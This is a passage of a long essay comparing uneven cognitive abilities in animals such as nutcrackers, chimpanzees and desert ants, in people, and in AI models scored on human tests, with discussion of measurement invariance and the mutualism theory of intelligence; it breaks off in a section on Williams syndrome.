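Some animals easily do things that hardly any person can. Researchers can't ask an animal to explain its answers or to imagine a distant planet, so when it fails a test, it is even harder than with people to tell whether it lacks the ability or the test was unsuitable. A high score is also ambiguous, because it may come from a good memory, sharp eyes or long practice.

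### Seven thousand hiding places

Clark's nutcracker, a bird of the crow family, lives high in the mountains of western North America. In autumn it collects pine seeds, carries up to 95 at a time in a pouch under its tongue, and buries them a few centimetres deep. Balda and Kamil report in *Linking Life Zones, Life History Traits, Ecology, and Spatial Cognition* that in a good year one bird can bury between 22,000 and 33,000 seeds in more than 7,000 places. It spends less than 30 seconds on each. In winter it digs the seeds up, sometimes through snow, and about 80% of the holes it digs contain seeds. London taxi drivers learn more streets than a nutcracker has hiding places, but they need years of study, and streets have names and signs.

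Watching wild nutcrackers can't prove that they remember where they buried seeds, because they might notice disturbed soil or just dig in likely places. Balda and Kamil therefore tested nutcrackers in a room with 180 holes in the floor, which the researchers could fill with sand or plug. After a bird buried its seeds, they removed all signs of digging, then let the bird back in a week later.

Balda and Kamil compared bird species that live on the same mountain in Arizona but depend on stored seeds to different degrees. Nutcrackers and pinyon jays rely on them for much of the winter. Western scrub jays and Mexican jays eat a wider range of food, and a scrub jay stores only about 6,000 seeds in a good autumn. As the researchers had predicted, nutcrackers and pinyon jays found their seeds more accurately than scrub jays did.

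A later experiment tested all four species up to 250 days after they had buried their seeds. Each seed was in one of six holes, so a bird digging at random would try 2.5 wrong holes on average before finding it. Nutcrackers and pinyon jays made fewer errors than the other two species, though they were only modestly accurate after 150 days or more. Scrub jays and Mexican jays also beat chance at every interval, so the specialists were better at something their relatives could also do.

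### Places but not colours

Nutcrackers might have done better because they are cleverer in general, or because captivity upsets them less. To check this, Olson, Kamil and colleagues gave the same four species two nearly identical tests, one of memory for colours and one of memory for places (*Performance of 4 Seed-Caching Corvid Species in Operant Tests*, 1995).

In the colour test, a bird pecked a red or green spot on a screen, then went to the back of the box and pecked a yellow light. When it returned, the screen showed both colours, and it got food for choosing the one it had not seen before. Each correct choice lengthened the delay before the next choice by 0.1 seconds, and each mistake shortened it by 0.2 seconds. The delay therefore settled where a bird's gains and losses balanced. If p is the share of correct choices,

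$$0.1p = 0.2(1-p), \qquad p = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The test measured how long each bird could remember a colour and still be right two thirds of the time. The four species did not differ significantly.

The same birds then took the place test, which was identical except that the spots differed in position instead of colour. This time the nutcrackers did far better than all three kinds of jay. If they had been more intelligent in general, or calmer in the box, they should have done better on colours too.

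Other evidence suggests that the advantage is narrow. Nutcrackers that learned to match pictures with a left or right response remembered a little over 500 pictures, compared with about 800 for pigeons. But *An investigation of non-spatial cognitive abilities in an asocial corvid* (Tornick, 2012) found that nutcrackers performed much like social birds of the crow family and social mammals in three other areas of cognition.

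A bird's way of life doesn't perfectly match its memory, though. Pinyon jays can bury up to 26,000 seeds in an autumn, but on the screen they remembered places no better than scrub jays and Mexican jays did. In *A comparison of four corvid species*, Gould-Beierle (2000) even found that nutcrackers did worse than pinyon jays and scrub jays in a maze that tested memory for places. Balda and Kamil's birds were also wild-caught and of unknown age, so some of the differences between species could come from practice.

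### Ayumu's glance

In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Inoue and Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu beat people at a memory task using numerals. Five different numerals between 1 and 9 appeared in random positions on a touchscreen, and white squares soon covered them. Ayumu then had to touch the squares in order, from the lowest hidden numeral to the highest. Someone guessing would be right once in 120 tries on average.

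In the hardest version, the numerals were visible for only 210 milliseconds, too short a time to look around the screen. Ayumu got about 80% right and nine university students about 40%, according to the Taipei Times (2007). When the numerals stayed visible three times as long, the students did much better, but Ayumu's accuracy barely changed. His mother, Ai, did worse than the average student, so the comparison doesn't show that chimpanzees in general beat people at this task.

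It was also unfair to the students. Ayumu had 500 trials in this test and had practised an easier version, while each student had 50 trials and no earlier practice. In Silberberg and Kearns's *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (2009), two people matched Ayumu after practising. Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two others on 15,000 trials over 15 weeks, using 650-millisecond displays. Terhune, Rothen and Cohen Kadosh report in *Correcting misconceptions about synaesthesia* (2013) that these two got 93% and 97% right on the 210-millisecond version. Terhune and colleagues were replying to a suggestion that Ayumu saw numerals in colour, and they concluded that his performance needed no extraordinary explanation.

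Tetsuro Matsuzawa was not persuaded, and told the writer Virginia Morell that the task is "something a chimpanzee can do immediately", according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2014). This is only partly true, since Ayumu began learning numerals at four and practised covering tasks from about five. But people have used numerals since childhood, so neither side compares chimpanzees and people with equal experience. Matsuzawa also reported in 2009 that chimpanzees could get 80% right with eight numerals at 210 milliseconds. Cook and Wilson trained people with only five numerals, so the best chimpanzees may still have an advantage on longer lists.

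Ayumu's skill doesn't show that chimpanzees have better working memories than people. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) reviews a range of experiments and estimates that chimpanzees can hold about two items in mind, like a child of four or five. That estimate may be too low. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* describes a search task in which the best chimpanzees remembered at least four boxes they had already chosen, and one remembered more than seven.

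Matsuzawa speculated that our ancestors lost this kind of memory as they gained language, according to Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans*. But if ordinary people can match Ayumu after a few months of practice, our ancestors may not have lost it. Ayumu's ability would then be more like that of SF, the student who learned to repeat about 80 digits, than like the nutcracker's.

### An ant's running total

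Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* search for dead insects on hot, bare ground. An ant may wander for hundreds of metres, turning constantly, but when it finds food it runs almost straight home. It does this by path integration, which means keeping a running total of how far it has gone in each direction. If the ant walks a series of short stretches, each with length ℓ and direction θ, the route home is

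$$\text{home} = -\sum_i \ell_i\,(\cos\theta_i,\ \sin\theta_i)$$

An ant that ends up 30 metres east and 40 metres north of its nest is 50 metres from it, whatever route it took. Ants get their direction mainly from the sun and the pattern of polarized light in the sky. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested how ants measure distance. They let ants walk 10 metres to a feeder, then lengthened some ants' legs with stilts and shortened others'. The ants had apparently measured the journey in steps, because on the way home those on stilts went about 15 metres before they started looking for the nest, and those with shortened legs went less than 6.

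The method fails predictably if an experimenter picks up an ant at the feeder and puts it down somewhere unfamiliar. The ant runs the distance and direction that would have taken it home from the feeder. Ants can also use landmarks, so they can sometimes find their way even when the running total is wrong.

*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) discusses a similar skill in pigeons, which can find their way home from over 100 kilometres away. Pothos and Widdows would not call an individual pigeon intelligent for this, just as they would not call a person intelligent for learning to walk. Homing is exceptional only when pigeons are compared with other species.

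### The wasp that repeats itself

Many books use the female digger wasp *Sphex* as an example of an animal that seems clever but acts mechanically. She drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance, and goes in to inspect the burrow. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the popular version, she repeats this for as long as anyone keeps moving the cricket. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett made the story famous, and Hofstadter called such mindless repetition "sphexish".

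The philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the story to its sources in *The Sphex Story* (2013) and found that the evidence had always been mixed. The naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who first described the repetition in 1879, moved one wasp's cricket about 40 times, and she checked the burrow every time. But wasps in another colony dragged the cricket straight in after two or three interruptions. Later experiments also found that wasps varied.

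Even the wasp that checked her burrow 40 times may have been behaving sensibly, since something could have entered while she was fetching the cricket, and checking takes little time. A naturalist kept moving the cricket away from the entrance, which doesn't happen in nature. Her behaviour does show a limit, but retelling this one odd failure without the exceptions made insects seem much more rigid than they are. People who collect a chatbot's silliest answers can misjudge it in the same way.

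### Separating the senses from the mind

An animal may exceed us because of its senses rather than its mind. Bats catch insects in the dark by making high-pitched calls and listening to the echoes. People cannot make or hear most of these calls, so we can infer little about how well we think from our inability to hunt this way. Some blind people learn to detect objects from the echoes of their own tongue clicks, which suggests that human brains can make some use of echoes that are audible to us.

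A fair comparison would give people the same information in a form they can perceive, such as a compass in place of the ant's view of polarized light and a step counter in place of its measure of distance. Most people would still lose track of their position after a few dozen turns unless they wrote the figures down. So the ant's advantage comes partly from its eyes and partly from how it combines the information.

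Gibson and Kamil (2005), in *The fine-grained spatial abilities of three seed-caching corvids*, tested how well nutcrackers, scrub jays and pinyon jays could detect small differences in the distance between two landmarks on a screen. Both kinds of jay made finer distinctions than the nutcrackers did, so better perception of distance can't explain why nutcrackers remember places well. Ayumu's case is less clear, because his steady accuracy with very brief displays might reflect how much he can see at a glance more than how well he remembers it.

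### Are animals bundles of specializations?

An adaptive specialization is an ability that natural selection has strengthened in one species to solve one ecological problem. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth argues in *Cognition, Evolution, and Behavior* (1998) that animal minds consist largely of distinct mechanisms, each suited to a particular kind of information. Sherry (1999) similarly treats memory in *Adaptive specialisations of memory in birds* as a biological process that natural selection can shape differently in different species.

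Different problems can have conflicting requirements, which is one reason to expect separate mechanisms. An ant has to update its running total with every step and reset it when it gets home, while a nutcracker has to remember thousands of locations for months without mixing them up. A single memory system would struggle to do both well.

Learning can also be specialized. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats sweetened water while a light flashed and a clicker sounded. Rats that later became ill avoided the sweet taste but not the light and noise. Rats that received an electric shock avoided the light and noise but not the taste. So the rats could learn about both signals and both punishments, but readily learned only the pairings that make sense in nature, where bad food causes illness and sudden noises can mean danger.

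The British psychologist Euan Macphail took nearly the opposite view. In *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), he proposed that no vertebrate species is more intelligent than any other, except for humans, who have language. He meant this as a null hypothesis, which researchers should accept until they have evidence against it. He argued that before concluding a species is less intelligent because it did worse than another, researchers have to show that it wasn't less hungry, less able to see the stimuli or less able to make the required response.

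This argument is useful because many supposed differences between species disappear when researchers change the test. But it is hard to refute, because a critic can always suggest another change. The colour and place tests are good evidence against it because hunger, the box and the response were the same in both. In 2001 Macphail and Johan Bolhuis replied that comparisons of food-storing birds had produced inconsistent results. The results from Gould-Beierle's maze are an example, so the case for the nutcracker's specialized memory is strong but not conclusive.

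### The general factor in animals

Even if nutcrackers as a species are specialized for remembering places, the individual birds that remember places best could also be the best at everything else. Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik concluded in their review *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017) that general intelligence probably exists in several species, including mice and some primates, alongside more specialized abilities.

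In a 2003 experiment, Louis Matzel and his colleagues gave 56 mice five different learning tasks. A single factor accounted for 38% of the variation in their scores, but one factor would account for at least 20% even if the tasks were unrelated. If every pair of tasks correlates equally, the factor's share equals the variance of the animals' overall levels, so the formula used earlier for people gives an average correlation of only about 0.23.

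In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020), Marc-Antoine Poirier and his colleagues combined 555 correlations from studies of many species. The average was even lower, at 0.185, compared with 0.52 to 0.66 for broad abilities in people. With ten tests, that average would give a typical animal a jaggedness index (J) of about 0.86 relative to its own species, compared with about 0.70 for people on the Wechsler tests.

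However, measurement error weakens correlations, and animal tests have a lot of it. A mouse may do badly because it is frightened, full or looking the other way. A 2018 meta-analysis by Maxime Cauchoix and colleagues put the average repeatability of animals' performance on cognitive tasks between 0.15 and 0.28. Spearman's correction for measurement error would raise the correlation of 0.185 to 0.66 if reliability were 0.28, and to an impossible 1.23 if it were 0.15. The correction is far too uncertain to give a true figure, but it shows that weak observed correlations are poor evidence that animals' abilities are independent.

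Errors can also inflate the correlations between tasks. A calm or hungry mouse, for example, may do better on every task that offers food, for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. So the evidence for a general factor in animals is suggestive, but much weaker than in people.

Some species also do better than others across many tasks. Burkart and colleagues discuss comparisons in which great apes generally outperform most monkeys. These results are evidence against the view that animals have only specialized abilities, and they allow a rough ranking of some primates. Ranking a nutcracker against an ant is harder because few tests suit both.

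### Apes and toddlers

Humans may have a specialization too. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The tests covered physical tasks, such as finding a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a tool, and social tasks, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze.

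Children and chimpanzees both averaged about 68% on the physical tests. On the social tests, the children averaged about 74% and both kinds of ape about 35%. If the children's advantage came from greater general intelligence, they should have been ahead on both. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have specialized abilities for learning from one another, which later let children acquire the rest of their culture's knowledge.

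The comparison probably favoured the children on the social tests, because the testers were human and an ape might learn more from another ape. The children also sat near a parent, while the apes usually watched from behind a barrier. But the experiment makes it doubtful that humans begin life with a large advantage in every area. It also suggests that a specialized ability can produce broad competence, because a child who learns well from other people can learn almost anything those people know.

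### What this means for the claim that selection favours generality

Karpathy's claim that natural selection pushes animals towards general ability is therefore only partly right. An animal that can't find food, avoid predators or raise young leaves few descendants, so selection favours adequate performance on all the tasks that its way of life requires, though not necessarily equal performance. Nutcrackers, for example, remember places, but not colours, better than their relatives do. Selection also doesn't improve performance on tasks that a species never faces, which may be why a displaced ant runs in the wrong direction.

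Even a very specialized animal is less narrow than many computer programs. A nutcracker has to tell full pinyon seeds, which are dark brown, from empty ones, which are yellow. It opens closed cones with its bill, carries seeds as far as 22 kilometres and feeds them to its chicks. Its memory for places would be useless if it could not also see well, fly and learn. A chess program can beat every human player without being able to see a board, pick up a piece or learn to play draughts.

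## AI systems measured on human scales

Chatbots are harder to compare with people than chess programs are, because chatbots can attempt almost every written test made for people. To find out whether chatbots are more uneven than people, researchers have to compare the gaps between a chatbot's scores on different tests with the gaps between a person's scores on the same tests.

### Two Gemini models on two tests

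Morris and colleagues illustrated their jaggedness index (J) with two Google models from 2025 and two tests, the AIME and ARC-AGI-1. The AIME is an American mathematics contest with 15 questions. In ARC-AGI-1, the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
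| AIME 2025, out of 15 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |
| J | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

J is the standard deviation of the z-scores, so with two tests it is simply half the gap between them. The gaps here are 3.01 and 1.82. How unusual such gaps would be in a person depends on the correlation r between the tests, because the gap between two z-scores has a standard deviation of

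$$\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

If r is 0.45, the figure used earlier for the subtests of an intelligence test, this comes to 1.05. About 4 people in 1,000 would then have a gap at least as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, in either direction. About 80 in 1,000, or an average of two in a class of 25, would have one at least as large as Gemini 3 Pro's.

These figures are rough because nobody seems to have measured the correlation between scores on the AIME and ARC-AGI-1. If the correlation were 0.3, the two figures would be 11 in 1,000 and 12 in 100. If it were 0.6, they would be less than 1 in 1,000 and 4 in 100.

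The human averages also come from different groups, since only students who do well in an earlier contest take the AIME. Using ordinary adults for maths too would probably raise J to about 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only about 16 people in 1,000 would then have a gap as large as Gemini 3 Pro's.

Two tests are also far too few to describe a mind. Morris and colleagues present the calculation only as an illustration of their method. GPT-5.4's J of about 2.7 is based on four broader scores, but their norms are less reliable.

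### Why full marks do not give a flat profile

A system that got everything right on both tests would still look uneven. Its z-scores would be

$$\frac{15-6.24}{3.5} = 2.50, \qquad \frac{100-64.2}{22.8} = 1.57$$

which gives a J of 0.47. The system would appear to be better at maths than at visual puzzles, but the difference would come entirely from how people's scores on the two tests are spread out.

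This ceiling effect also makes it hard to tell whether models are becoming more even. Gemini 2.5 Pro's maths score could rise by at most 0.51 standard deviations, while its visual score could rise by 2.59. Morris and colleagues interpret the fall in J from 1.50 to 0.91 as a sign that Gemini's abilities were becoming smoother. The newer model improved greatly on the visual puzzles, but the AIME could not have shown an equal improvement in mathematical ability. As models approach full marks on any set of human tests, their J will approach a number that depends only on the tests.

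### Ten abilities, scored in 2025

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, scored two OpenAI models on a much wider range of abilities. They define artificial general intelligence as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which combines Carroll's three layers of human abilities with an older theory. Each ability is worth 10 points.

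| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are out of date, since OpenAI has released several models after GPT-5. But the website by Hendrycks and colleagues lists only these two, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still uses their table for its profile of a frontier model.

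GPT-5 got full marks for maths and none for storing long-term memories, such as yesterday's shopping list. It got four of the six points for producing ideas and words fluently, but none of the four for not making things up. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can disguise such weaknesses. For example, a model that can read a very long conversation may seem to remember it, although it is only rereading the text each time.

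The standard deviation of the ten scores, as percentages of full marks, rose from 27 points for GPT-4 to 31 for GPT-5. By this measure, GPT-5 was slightly more uneven, even though its total score was more than double GPT-4's. However, GPT-4 could not process images or sound, so several of its scores were at the bottom of the scale and could not differ from one another.

Neither figure is a J, because Hendrycks and colleagues did not give the tests to people. Without human averages and standard deviations, a score of 4 out of 10 could be typical of adults or far below average. Hendrycks and colleagues say that full marks represent a highly proficient person who has mastered all ten abilities, so they don't represent a typical graduate. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the models fail the definition because it requires parity across the whole profile,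 but many well-educated people might fail for the same reason.

The total also depends on how one combines the scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares several kinds of average, on the grounds that a severe weakness in one ability usually impairs a person's whole functioning. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because its memory score is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the profile as well as the total.

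### Google DeepMind's proposal

Burnell and colleagues propose to supply the missing human comparison by giving the same tasks, instructions and tools to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The tasks should be private, so that no system has trained on them, and an independent group should check the results. Their ten faculties include some that Hendrycks and colleagues do not score separately, such as attention, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking).

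They have published only hypothetical profiles so far and say good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are still scarce. In their view, a system that scored below the human median on even one faculty would have "significant cognitive weaknesses".

Most people would have such weaknesses too. About 1 adult in 11 would be at or above the median on all ten faculties if every pair correlated at 0.5, and about 1 in 1,000 if the faculties were unrelated. A system could therefore fail to meet this standard and still be less uneven than a typical person. The standard is useful for finding gaps in a system, but not for showing that it has more gaps than people do.

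### Newer profiles

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 models on text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared their scores with published human results. On seven of the tasks, more than 70% of the models scored over one human standard deviation from the human average. When human scores follow a bell curve, only about 32% of people are that far from the average. Larger models' scores were not consistently closer to human scores.

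This shows that the models were unlike people, which is slightly different from being uneven. A model that scored 2 standard deviations above average on every measure would be very unlike a typical person but have a perfectly flat profile. Some of the measures, such as how much a distracting word increases errors, also aren't simple scores. Hou and colleagues tested only models whose files anyone can download, not the leading commercial chatbots.

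*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* tests some leading models from 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. On one task, a player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that cannot contain one. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when the boxes appeared only as a picture, and 0.99 when a text description accompanied the picture. The format made no significant difference to the scores of the 11 people who took the test.

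People did better on Raven's matrices when the puzzles used pictures, while models generally did better with text versions made of letters and symbols. People in an earlier study solved 81% of the picture puzzles, but nine people who tried the text versions solved about 44%. A model's profile would therefore show a weakness in abstract reasoning if it were based on pictures, but might show a strength if it were based on text.

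Similarly, Hou and colleagues found that models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. But for the 41 models with enough usable data, the probabilities they calculated for each possible answer were about as good a guide as people's stated confidence, or slightly better. The models did not use this information when stating their confidence, much as children who worked in markets in India could subtract at a stall but not on paper.

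### Whether a test measures the same thing in a model

In people, repeating digits is a reasonable test of working memory. In a model that can still see the digits, it may only test copying. Psychologists say that a test has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain the idea with a simple equation for a person's score X on a test item:

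$$X = \alpha + \lambda\xi + \varepsilon$$

Here ξ is the underlying ability, λ is how strongly the item depends on it, α is the score that someone with an ability of zero would get on average, and ε is random error. The test is invariant if people and models with the same ability have the same distribution of scores:

$$F(X \mid \xi, \text{group}) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

Training can raise a score on one kind of test above what general ability would produce. When SF practised remembering digits, he raised his α on digit tests without changing his ξ. A model trained on thousands of similar questions may likewise score far above its general ability. The AIME's questions become public after the contest, so a later model may have trained on the same ones. Such training could exaggerate the model's jaggedness by making its strongest score too high.

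Removing part of a task can also break invariance. In one of Hou and colleagues' tasks, the player must press a button for one colour and do nothing for another. People pressed wrongly 21% of the time because they had to respond quickly. None of the nine largest models without a built-in reasoning mode made this mistake, but they had no time limit, so their perfect scores are weak evidence of self-control.

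An average score can also mislead. Suppose a personality test asks people to rate statements from 1 to 5, and half the statements are reversed, so agreeing lowers the score. A model that answers 4 to everything will score 4 on half the items and 2 on the rest, for an average of 3. Sühr and colleagues point out that human averages are also close to 3, so the model would seem to have a normal personality.

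Researchers test for invariance by checking whether the items correlate in the same pattern in both groups. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), models' answers to personality tests fit the human pattern poorly. The evidence on abilities is more mixed. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes a study in which David Ilić and Gilles Gignac expected to find separate human abilities, such as reasoning and mathematical knowledge, in models' scores. They found a general factor and one other factor, which combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

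Hou and colleagues found that two working memory tasks correlated at 0.32 in people but only 0.08 in models. But they found no statistically significant difference between people and models in the overall grouping of five tasks.

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests for AI instead, but human tests are still useful for some purposes. If Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 41% of a set of puzzles and people solved 64%, the model did worse on those puzzles, whatever they measure. Invariance matters when someone infers from those scores that the model has poor visual reasoning and will therefore struggle with maps or diagrams. Tests made only for AI could make such predictions more reliable, but they could not show whether AI systems are more uneven than people.

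### The measurement that would settle it

None of these studies gave one group of people and a set of leading models the same wide range of new tasks. To do this, researchers could recruit about a thousand adults and write 20 or 30 tasks covering different abilities in several formats. They would have to choose the tasks before seeing how any model did, because choosing tasks that are easy for people and hard for chatbots would guarantee a high J. They would also have to keep the tasks private and make them hard enough that neither the people nor the models got full marks.

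They could then calculate J for every person and model and see where the models fall in the human range. More tasks would make the comparison much more informative. With two tests, about 4 people in 1,000 would have a J of 1.50 or more. In the Swiss study, which used 20 scores, the highest J among 569 healthy adults was about 1.28. A model with a J of 1.50 on 20 tasks would therefore be more uneven than any of them. A model with a J of 0.91 would be more uneven than about five people in six.

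Everyone should also take a second version of the tests, because scores can vary between attempts. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.79 on a hard picture version of the box task, with a standard deviation of 0.24 over three attempts. If a model's high J came mostly from such variation, the model would be erratic rather than uneven. If its J were well outside the human range and its profile had the same shape on both versions, that would be strong evidence for Karpathy's view that human abilities are more coupled. If most models fell well inside the range, that would support the view that AI is just one more uneven mind.

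Even this study would miss some of the best-known failures, because J works badly for tasks that nearly every adult gets right, such as realizing that a car has to be at the repair shop to be repaired. Researchers could test these tasks separately by giving people and models several hundred such questions and counting how many each gets wrong.

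## How evolution, development and training produce uneven abilities

Two profiles can be equally uneven for different reasons. One person may be bad at arithmetic because of an inherited weakness with numbers, and another because they missed two years of school. Ordinary lessons will probably help the second person more. So even if people and chatbots had similar jaggedness indexes (J), human profiles might be of little use for predicting where chatbots fail. Karpathy thinks the comparison fails at this point, because evolution shaped animal minds and companies shape AI systems. To test his claim, we need to know how each process affects strengths and weaknesses.

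### Evolution

Brain tissue is expensive. The human brain is about 2% of a person's weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Natural selection should therefore enlarge an ability only while the extra benefit exceeds the extra cost. Suppose an ability that uses s units of tissue brings a benefit of v√s, so that each unit helps less than the one before, and every unit costs c. The benefit minus the cost is highest when

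$$s = \left(\frac{v}{2c}\right)^2$$

In this model, an ability worth twice as much to the animal gets four times as much tissue. The nutcracker's memory for places is an ability of this kind. But every useful ability gets some tissue, because the first unit brings a large benefit for the resources it uses. The animal therefore ends up with a few strong abilities and adequate skill at the rest.

Selection also puts more pressure on an animal's worst ability than training puts on a model's, because failing at one essential task can undo success at the others. Suppose an animal must find food, avoid predators and raise young to leave descendants, and its chances of success are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. Its chance of succeeding at all three is the product, about 0.41. AI training mostly improves an average, which here would be about 0.77. Raising the weakest ability by 0.1 improves the product by 20%,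 while raising one of the others by 0.1 improves it by only 11%. Both changes improve the average by the same amount.

This supports Karpathy's argument in *The space of minds* that failure has worse consequences for animals than for AI, though he overstates it by saying that failing at any task means death. Most animals can fail and try again, and people share food and divide up work, so someone who can't find their way home can rely on someone who can.

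A changing environment should favour learning over inborn skills, because a skill fitted to one food or climate loses its value when that food or climate changes. Karmiloff-Smith (1998), in *Development itself is the key to understanding developmental disorders*, argues that human evolution selected more for a strong capacity to learn than for prior knowledge. She contrasts this with the "Swiss army knife" view, in which genes specify separate brain circuits for language, understanding other minds and so on. Both views must allow for much learning, since children can learn skills such as long division that our evolutionary ancestors did not need.

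Evolution can explain what people in general find easy. It explains much less about why people who are good at vocabulary tend to be good at reasoning, because that is a correlation among people who share nearly all of their evolutionary history. We have to look at how individuals develop to explain it.

### Abilities that help each other grow

The positive correlations between mental abilities, called the positive manifold, are usually explained by one underlying capacity, such as mental speed, that affects every ability. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) showed that the correlations could arise without such a capacity if abilities help each other develop. They compare the mind to a lake. Lakes with clear water may also have more plants and more kinds of fish because each of these things helps the others, so biologists don't have to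 assume a single hidden cause.

Their theory is called mutualism. Let x be the level of an ability, a its speed of growth, and K the level it would reach alone, which depends on limits such as the size of the relevant brain system. M is how much one ability helps another. Ability i then grows at the rate

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{M_{ij}\,x_j x_i}{K_i}$$

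Without the second term, growth would slow down and stop at K. The second term adds the help from other abilities, so growth stops at a higher level:

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

If vocabulary and reasoning each help the other with a strength of 0.3, a child with a K of 10 for both reaches 14.3 for both. A child with a K of 13 for vocabulary and 10 for reasoning reaches 17.6 for vocabulary and 15.3 for reasoning. The second child's reasoning is also higher because a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn to reason.

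If the two K values are unrelated across children and vary equally, the correlation between the final abilities is

$$r = \frac{2m}{1+m^2}$$

where m is the strength of the help. With m at 0.3, the correlation is 0.55, which is about as high as the correlations between people's broad abilities.

With more abilities, weaker links are enough to make them correlate. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities and unrelated K values. When every M was 0.05, the abilities correlated at about 0.5, and statistical analysis showed a general factor even though the simulation contained no general ability. The result was similar when they made a few links negative, as when learning chess takes time away from other subjects. When they made links stronger within groups of abilities than between groups, the simulation produced both broad abilities and a general factor, much like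 Carroll's layers. With very weak links between groups, the abilities would resemble Gardner's nearly independent intelligences.

In this model, two people can also have the same overall level for different reasons. One may have an exceptional memory that helped their other abilities, while another may have no weak points.

### Whether mutualism is true

The theory predicts that abilities correlate weakly in babies and more strongly later. Van der Maas and colleagues cite a study of babies aged 7 and 12 months that found much lower correlations than researchers usually find in older children. But tests of babies are less reliable, which would lower the measured correlations even if the theory were wrong.

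Rogier Kievit and his colleagues tested the theory more directly in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017). People who began with better vocabularies improved more at reasoning (a correlation of 0.20), and those who began with better reasoning improved more at vocabulary (0.14). Kievit, Hofman and Nation found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (2019).

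These effects account for only about 4% and 2% of the differences in how much the older group improved, though small effects could add up over a childhood. The evidence is also observational, so good schools or talkative parents might improve both abilities at different times, which could look like one ability helping the other.

A rival explanation, process overlap theory, doesn't assume that abilities help each other. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, each test question requires several mental processes, and no process is necessary for every question. Scores on different tests correlate because the tests share some of these processes. *How Executive Processes Explain the Overlap between Working Memory Capacity and Fluid Intelligence* describes the most widely shared processes, such as ignoring distractions and switching between rules, as a bottleneck.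 For example, someone who keeps track of the rules on only half the questions can't get more than about half right, however good they are with shapes or words.

Evidence for these shared processes is mixed. Frischkorn and von Bastian's *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (2021) reanalysed data from tests of ignoring distractions, switching tasks and clearing old information from memory. The common factor seemed to be general speed, which isn't one of the control processes the theory emphasizes.

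Process overlap theory predicts that the correlations would disappear if researchers could measure each mental process separately, whereas mutualism predicts that they would remain because the processes themselves grew together. Both theories could be partly right, as van der Maas and colleagues accept.

Both theories could also apply to language models. A language model uses the same network for every subject, so learning about one subject can help with another, and a weakness in a process that many tasks need could limit performance on all of them. Models that score well on one test do tend to score well on others. So the different origin of a model's abilities doesn't by itself make them independent of one another.

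### Williams syndrome

Children with Williams syndrome are born without a small piece of chromosome 7. The syndrome affects about 1 in 7,500 births, according to *Logic and felicity in the face of intellectual disability*, and the average IQ is about 60. Adults with the syndrome are usually much better at vocabulary and recognizing faces than at number tasks and spatial tasks such as copying patterns. Some theorists, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, took this as evidence that genes build separate modules for different abilities, and that the syndrome damages some modules and spares others.

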